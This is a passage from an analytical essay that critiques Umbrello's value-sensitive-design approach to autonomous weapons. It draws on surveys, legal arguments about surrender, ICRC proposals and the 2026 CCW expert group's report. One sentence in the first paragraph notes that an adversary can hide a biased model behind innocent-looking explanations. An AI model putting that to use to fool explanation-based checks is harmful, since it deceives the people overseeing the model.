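Recent tests give reasons for caution about LIME and SHAP. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), both tools scored below 0.50 for robustness on two financial datasets. The researchers regard that level as highly unstable and excluded both tools from their main analysis. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested faithfulness, or whether an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Both tools had a violation rate of 6% on housing data, but on wine-quality data the rate was 20% for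 LIME and 26% for SHAP. SHAP was generally the more stable of the two in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026). But its explanations shift with the way the data represent each feature, while LIME's shift with its random sampling, according to the review of earlier work in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). Explanation methods also often disagree about the same prediction, and an adversary can hide a biased model behind innocent-looking explanations.

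The housing, wine and financial data are tables of figures, so we can infer little from these failure rates about how the tools would perform on images from an aircraft. The rates are still a reason for a military to test the explanations as well as the weapon. Umbrello hopes the tools will help people understand the weapon's behaviour in closer to real time, but if an attack is unsupervised, nobody will be reading the explanations while it happens. They would be more useful to engineers beforehand and to investigators afterwards.

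Manual override fits awkwardly with full autonomy for a similar reason. Umbrello argues elsewhere in the dissertation that a fully autonomous weapon doesn't need a kill switch, yet the second hierarchy includes one. He presents the override as an option that leaves the weapon's technical autonomy intact. That is coherent as a description of the machine, which can be capable of operating alone and still stop on command. But whenever someone can use the switch, the weapon is supervised, which puts it at level 4 of Sharkey's scale. The hierarchy seems to describe a weapon that a military could use with or without supervision, and Umbrello doesn't say when each is appropriate.

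### Secrecy and the missing trial

Umbrello did not apply the four phases to a real weapon. He leaves it to future research to translate values into requirements in full for a particular weapon and see how well the method works. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, looked for reports of projects that had completed the conceptual, empirical and technical parts of value sensitive design. She found few for any technology and none for autonomous systems. She adds that practitioners may use the method without publishing what they did.

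She supports using the method for weapons but expects secrecy to obstruct it. Security restrictions may keep outsiders away from the technical work, so stakeholders discuss values only in the abstract and never see how engineers apply them. She suggests using hypothetical cases, or holding separate discussions with different groups so that classified information doesn't pass between them. Either would let more people take part, but outsiders still couldn't check whether the finished weapon reflected what they had said. Military procurement is also slow and poorly suited to repeated redesign, and the people who worked on the values may have changed jobs by the time a prototype needs revision.

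Boshuijzen-van Burken sees the public controversy over autonomous weapons as an advantage because designers can study public debates, social media and published principles for military AI to learn what people care about. This gets around some of the secrecy, although the loudest participants may not be typical. She notes that opponents of a controversial technology tend to be louder than its supporters, and that most people say little.

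She criticizes Umbrello's 2019 article and a 2020 paper he wrote with two colleagues. She argues that consulting mainly military stakeholders undermines his hope that the method will make the weapons more acceptable to society. She also thinks he treats a weapon as ethically neutral until someone programs the laws of war into it, which conflicts with his premise that technology is never neutral. In her view, designers also make ethical choices when they select sensors, set thresholds and decide whether false positives or false negatives matter more.

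The dissertation answers part of this. Umbrello no longer reduces ethical design to programming rules, and his hierarchies cover testing, explanation and monitoring. But her point about thresholds still applies. In the vehicle example, engineers could make the classifier more cautious so that it flagged fewer civilian vehicles. It would then miss more military ones, which might go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. "Model validation" gives engineers no guidance on how to make that choice.

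### What people want from such weapons

Verdiesen (2017) used value sensitive design to structure her master's thesis at Delft, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*. She concentrated on the empirical part of the method and did not design a weapon. She surveyed 239 people working for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military personnel. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) reported these results in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, along with a second survey of 294 civilians recruited online.

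All participants read about a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul. It attacks an approaching car, killing four suspected insurgents and five children playing nearby. The researchers varied only the description of the drone: human-operated, autonomous, or autonomous and able to weigh its options. Participants then rated statements from 0 to 100. Defence staff gave the human-operated drone 41 for trust and each autonomous drone 30. They thought the human-operated drone showed more respect for human dignity (36, against 28 or less for the others). The civilians saw little difference on either measure, but both groups were more worried by the autonomous drones.

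The answers about blame are more relevant to Umbrello's proposal. When asked whether the drone itself was to blame, the civilians gave an average of 29 for the human-operated one and about 50 for the autonomous ones. Defence staff gave low scores for all of them. If many civilians are inclined to blame the machine, designers and commanders may find it easier to avoid blame than Umbrello would like. But the evidence is thin, because neither sample was representative and the researchers had not tested their questions. They also later acknowledged that one of their nine "values", anxiety, is really an emotion.

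Asking people to rate values one at a time also makes it easy to want everything. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, therefore gave 1,980 Australians a limited budget with which to improve two machines. Participants could afford at most about a quarter of the available options. For a drone that drops bombs, they chose as follows:

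| Design option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Attachment for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

The other machine was a submarine that clears mines. For this one, 31% of participants chose full autonomy and 61% required human permission only when the submarine was less than 99% certain. Participants explained that they wanted more human control where mistakes were more likely to hurt people.

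Some of the 72% who didn't choose to have a human involved in bombing decisions may still have wanted one. The options had different prices, which the researchers set with experts, and more people might have chosen a cheaper form of human control. Participants also couldn't ask for anything missing from the options, which experts and campaign groups had helped to draw up. Participants' written reasons may be more useful to designers than the percentages. The researchers had offered video recordings to provide accountability, but many people chose them to establish what had happened or to improve the drone. A value hierarchy that linked recordings only to accountability would have left out these other reasons.

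Verdiesen and Dignum asked twelve experts from the military, government, industry, research and campaigning to rank what a weapon should do if it detected people aiming at soldiers who were clearing a road. The experts preferred that it only warn the soldiers. Their next choice was that it ask permission to attack. The two options in which it attacked automatically ranked below that, and a discussion of values changed only the order of those two. So even with soldiers under threat, these experts did not favour the kind of weapon Umbrello was designing for, although twelve people are too few to represent their professions.

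### Whose values prevail

None of these studies was designed to consult people in places where the weapons might be used. Enemy soldiers and civilians near a target both count as indirect stakeholders. Umbrello represents them mainly through the laws of armed conflict, which he treats as expressing the values of the international community. This gives them some protection that doesn't depend on a manufacturer's goodwill, but they still have no say in the design.

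Designers could get a better sense of these people's views without consulting an enemy in wartime. They could interview civilians who have lived through air strikes, refugees from recent wars, former combatants and humanitarian workers, who might raise requirements that a military customer would overlook. A soldier who has tried to surrender, for instance, would want to know how the machine recognises surrender, and neither of Umbrello's hierarchies includes a requirement for this. They do include an interface for recourse, which would suit someone challenging a refused loan, but a driver whom a weapon has misidentified will not get to use it.

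Consultation wouldn't settle every conflict. Boshuijzen-van Burken discusses Jacobs and Huldtgren's (2018) argument that value sensitive design needs explicit ethical commitments. Without them, designers can't distinguish moral values from mere preferences, and may follow the majority even when this severely harms a minority. The danger is greater with weapons, because the people who pay for the design and the people it may kill can be on opposite sides of a war.

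Umbrello can reply that the laws of armed conflict supply the missing commitment. They forbid designers to ignore civilians even if a customer would prefer it. But they don't specify how many civilian vehicles a classifier may wrongly flag to catch one more military vehicle, and Umbrello doesn't say who should decide.

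## Deciding which autonomous weapons to permit

In the conclusion of his dissertation, Umbrello says that people can have meaningful human control over some fully autonomous weapons, but only "certain aerial" ones. He excludes "human-like" fully autonomous weapons, on the ground or elsewhere. He also thinks states should prohibit any type that its makers cannot introduce in small steps, monitor throughout its life and redesign when necessary.

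Umbrello is a little more favorable to such weapons in the dissertation than in the 2021 paper, where he disclaimed any advocacy of them. He now calls control of this kind "preferable" and asks armed forces and policymakers to consider it seriously. But he also writes that autonomous weapons need a fine awareness of context, that current technology limits this awareness, and that states should prohibit the weapons until they have it. He therefore appears to support a prohibition for now, though he argues that some aerial weapons could be permissible in principle.

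### Air and ground

In the 2021 paper, Umbrello gives a reason for treating ground weapons differently from aircraft. He expects ground weapons to meet changing situations more often, even inside the area planners have marked out. They are closer to their targets, take in more detail, and have to reconcile their orders with what they find. He therefore thinks they seem to take on more moral agency, and that planning may not be enough to control them.

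Umbrello doesn't rule out every ground weapon. Engineers might be able to build one that responds to an officer who fights alongside it or supervises the mission, though a supervised weapon would not be fully autonomous.

Umbrello's reason depends on how much can change after planning ends, and altitude is a poor guide to that. A ground robot guarding a fenced runway at night may meet few surprises, while an aircraft hunting for military trucks along a busy road will meet many. It would be better to distinguish weapons that attack targets people have already chosen from weapons that search for targets in changing surroundings.

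Diplomats have made a similar distinction. Since the 2010s, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of its expert group explained that the group's working description of an autonomous weapon covers a weapon that chooses among targets in a category set by the people planning or carrying out an attack. It excludes a weapon that attacks only a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that those people have identified themselves.

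Under this reading, Umbrello's easiest cases, such as a machine that flew the F-16 mission, are not autonomous weapons. The remaining aerial weapons choose their own targets and raise the same difficulty he associates with ground weapons.

Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross also describes autonomous weapons as a present reality, and warns that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. These accounts are secondhand or general, and they don't establish how much any particular drone decided. But they make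 it hard to assume that aerial weapons will mostly have fixed targets.

Umbrello admits that bans on specific types could leave loopholes. If a treaty banned only ground weapons, for instance, a manufacturer could put the same targeting software in a low-flying drone. A rule based on how the weapon finds its targets would close that loophole, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it, because the relevant differences are in the software and the orders.

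### Fighters who are out of combat

The laws of armed conflict protect some soldiers as well as civilians. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of combat. A person has this status if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose it if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The protection applies even when the attacker fails to recognise their status but should have.

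Critics doubt that machines can pick up the subtle cues this requires, an objection set out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Umbrello and Wood (2021) make the requirement even harder to meet in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*. They argue that a healthy, armed soldier who has not surrendered can also be out of combat if he is powerless against the enemy in front of him.

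In Umbrello and Wood's main example, tanks cross a desert during the First Gulf War and meet Iraqi infantry who have only small arms, which cannot harm the tanks. No civilians or other coalition troops are nearby, and the tank crews see no sign that the Iraqis can call for help. Umbrello and Wood conclude that the crews may drive past the Iraqis, disarm them or take them prisoner, but may not simply kill them. If the Iraqis refuse an order to throw down their rifles, they lose this protection.

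In a second version, coalition foot soldiers accompany the tanks. The Iraqis are just as outmatched, but they can kill the foot soldiers, so they are still in combat. The test is therefore whether soldiers can harm their enemy, not whether they can defend themselves. Umbrello and Wood use this distinction to explain why an army may shell troops who have no defence against artillery.

The same test could protect many soldiers from an autonomous weapon, because the weapon has no crew to kill and a sufficiently advanced one may be almost impossible to damage with a rifle. Since weapons differ in what can damage them, Umbrello and Wood think each may need its own standard for deciding who is out of combat. The weapon would also have to determine whether the soldiers could harm anyone else, such as friendly troops over the next hill, so a camera that recognises raised hands would not be enough.

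This creates a problem for Umbrello's preference for aerial weapons, because infantry are more likely to be powerless against an aircraft high above them than against a robot on the ground. If he and Wood are right about the law, the weapons he considers easiest to control may also be the ones that most often should not be fired.

Umbrello and Wood's reading of the law is open to question, though. The Iraqi infantry might reach coalition foot soldiers the next day, and it isn't clear how far ahead an attacker should look. They discuss a similar objection about a train carrying tanks to a distant front, which the law allows an enemy to attack. They concede they have no direct answer, but point out that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. That inconsistency is a reason to clarify the law, but it doesn't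 show that the law should adopt their wider protection.

In the published peer reviews of *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, a reviewer with more than 20 years of military experience thought autonomous weapons were hardly more efficient than humans and had very limited social and emotional abilities. However, Umbrello and Wood make a conditional argument that the law requires autonomous weapons to judge who is hors de combat. They don't claim that current weapons can do so.

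In his dissertation, Umbrello cites their paper as an argument that certain aerial weapons may be permissible. This is an odd summary, because the paper mainly adds to what a lawful weapon must be able to do. It supports his next point much better, that weapons without this awareness should be prohibited.

### Weapons too precise to kill

A more capable weapon might avoid civilians and recognise surrender, but Umbrello accepts that it could then violate the principle of limitation, which forbids weapons and tactics that cause unnecessary suffering. Nathan Gabriel Wood argued in *The problem with killer robots* (2020) that if autonomous weapons became as fast and precise as their supporters predict, killing with them would be unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

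Suppose a machine could reliably shoot the rifle out of an enemy's hands. The law does not expect a human soldier to try this because he would risk being shot, but the machine has no life to protect.

In *The future of war* (2020), Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis argued that lethal autonomous weapons might make conflict more ethical. In his dissertation, Umbrello concedes that weapons with the abilities he and others had described would violate the principle of limitation.

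Umbrello probably concedes too much. Wood's argument gives a reason not to kill when a weapon could disable someone instead, but it doesn't show that the weapon itself is unlawful. The same machine could destroy an empty missile launcher or disable a vehicle without killing its crew. The argument does imply that a weapon precise enough to spare people should be designed with a way to do so. Neither of Umbrello's value hierarchies includes this requirement.

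### Dignity and a rule about targets

Umbrello's other major concession is to the argument that autonomous weapons damage human dignity. He says he is partial to it because he values martial virtues that armies set aside when they leave fighting to machines. But he doubts that anyone can define dignity precisely enough for a binding treaty.

If killing people by machine offends dignity, a treaty could prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people without having to define dignity. The ICRC (2026) recommended such a rule in a working paper for the expert group's final session. It also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is one, but a school is not, because it becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it and may be a civilian building again by the time the weapon arrives.

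This rule fits Umbrello's concessions better than his division between air and ground does. A weapon that attacks only radar stations has much less need to recognise surrender, and it does not target individual people. But tanks have crews and radar stations have staff, who might try to surrender. Civilians may also be nearby, so planners would still have to judge proportionality and limit the mission.

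### Starting from permission or from prohibition

Umbrello begins with the conditions under which a fully autonomous weapon could be acceptable. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the opposite end in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They give human control three functions:

- A human acts as a fail-safe, who can stop a malfunction from leading to an unlawful attack.
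- Human control ensures that somebody can be held legally responsible.
- It ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules that vary with the weapon, its targets and its surroundings. But they would require a high level of human control by default and let states relax it only through agreed exceptions, such as one for systems that defend against incoming missiles.

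Umbrello's proposal does best on the second function, since he wants identifiable people to answer for the weapon. He could say that it also performs the third, because people set the mission's aims and limits, though they don't decide on each target. The first function, acting as a fail-safe, is the hardest for his proposal to perform. Designers and planners can prepare for failures they foresee, but a fail-safe is most valuable when something unexpected happens, and nobody is watching a fully autonomous weapon at that point.

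Missile defence is a good case for an exception. Singapore's delegate pointed out that people cannot intervene meaningfully when missiles arrive within seconds (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The surroundings are also relatively predictable, and the targets are not people. Amoroso and Tamburrini can therefore permit some very fast systems without also permitting a military to send an unsupervised aircraft to hunt for vehicles. Their approach also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which seems reasonable because nobody has published a trial of Umbrello's method on a real weapon.

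Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that having a human present achieves as much as such rules assume. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), she argues that people who work within an AI weapon system have to adapt to its speed and its way of presenting the world, and that this undermines their ability to act as moral agents. Her argument counts against the idea, which Umbrello also rejects, that an operator with a veto is enough.

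But it threatens his alternative too. If planners rely on software to nominate targets and estimate civilian harm, their judgement may be compromised before the weapon takes off. Umbrello would then have to apply his conditions to the planning software as well as the weapon.

### A binding treaty and its critics

Many campaigners want more than voluntary standards. The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) argues for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In a March 2026 statement to the expert group, it said that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). It argues elsewhere that people must adequately understand a weapon's effects in the context where they use it, and that this depends partly on predictability, reliability and traceability. Umbrello could agree with nearly all of this.

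The argument for making such rules binding is that states otherwise decide for themselves what counts as control. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law, while Russia said that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This dispute matters for Umbrello's conditions because a military that designs, tests and approves its own weapon in secret could claim to satisfy them, and no outsider would be able to dispute the claim.

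Jai Galliott, a military ethicist and former serviceman, argues against a blanket ban in his foreword to Umbrello's *Designed for Death*. He predicts that only states that don't intend to build autonomous weapons would sign it, and that the major powers would build them anyway, leaving those weapons ungoverned. He calls this "virtue signalling" and recommends the book as a middle path.

Galliott's objection about who would sign has some merit, but it applies less well to a treaty that prohibits some weapons and regulates others. It also applies to Umbrello's proposal, since a state that refuses a ban may refuse design standards too. The foreword recommends the book, so it is not an independent assessment. Boshuijzen-van Burken's criticisms are independent, but they concern Umbrello's articles, not the book.

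### What states have agreed

The major powers take part in the CCW, which avoids the problem that Galliott describes. But states there decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The expert group adopted its final report in early September 2026, after three years of work. A draft from December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the final phrase is "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old wording could suggest that people had to control a weapon continuously while it operated. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

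That list closely resembles Umbrello's two levels but omits his tracking and tracing conditions. Bangladesh raised a related worry during the talks, warning that human involvement could become merely remote or procedural.

The table compares Umbrello's requirements with the final report, as the group's chair and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describe it.

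| Umbrello's requirement | The expert group's final report |
|---|---|
| Planners limit the mission | Requires control and human judgment, and specifies how people exercise them |
| Engineers make the weapon respond to reasons | No longer refers to design and development |
| Someone understands the weapon | Requires that people can understand its use and expected effects, but no longer refers to explainability |
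| Someone answers for its effects | Includes measures on responsibility, but no longer refers to traceability |
| Makers monitor it throughout its life | Includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of its life |
| States prohibit weapons that fail | Restricts weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law |

The operational half of his proposal survives much better than the design half. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text, which also lost its reference to ethical considerations.

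A future agreement could still include parts of the design half. Many states already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and an agreement could require reviewers to examine error rates, test results and monitoring plans, and to name someone who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. The tracking condition would be much harder to write into law, because states would have to agree on which moral reasons are relevant, and whose. Outside checks would also meet resistance. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, and that the report creates no new legal obligations.

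Support for negotiating a binding agreement has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, and nearly 100 had backed negotiations by the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

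Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked the conference from launching formal negotiations. States instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states that opposed the references to design can block any attempt to restore them.
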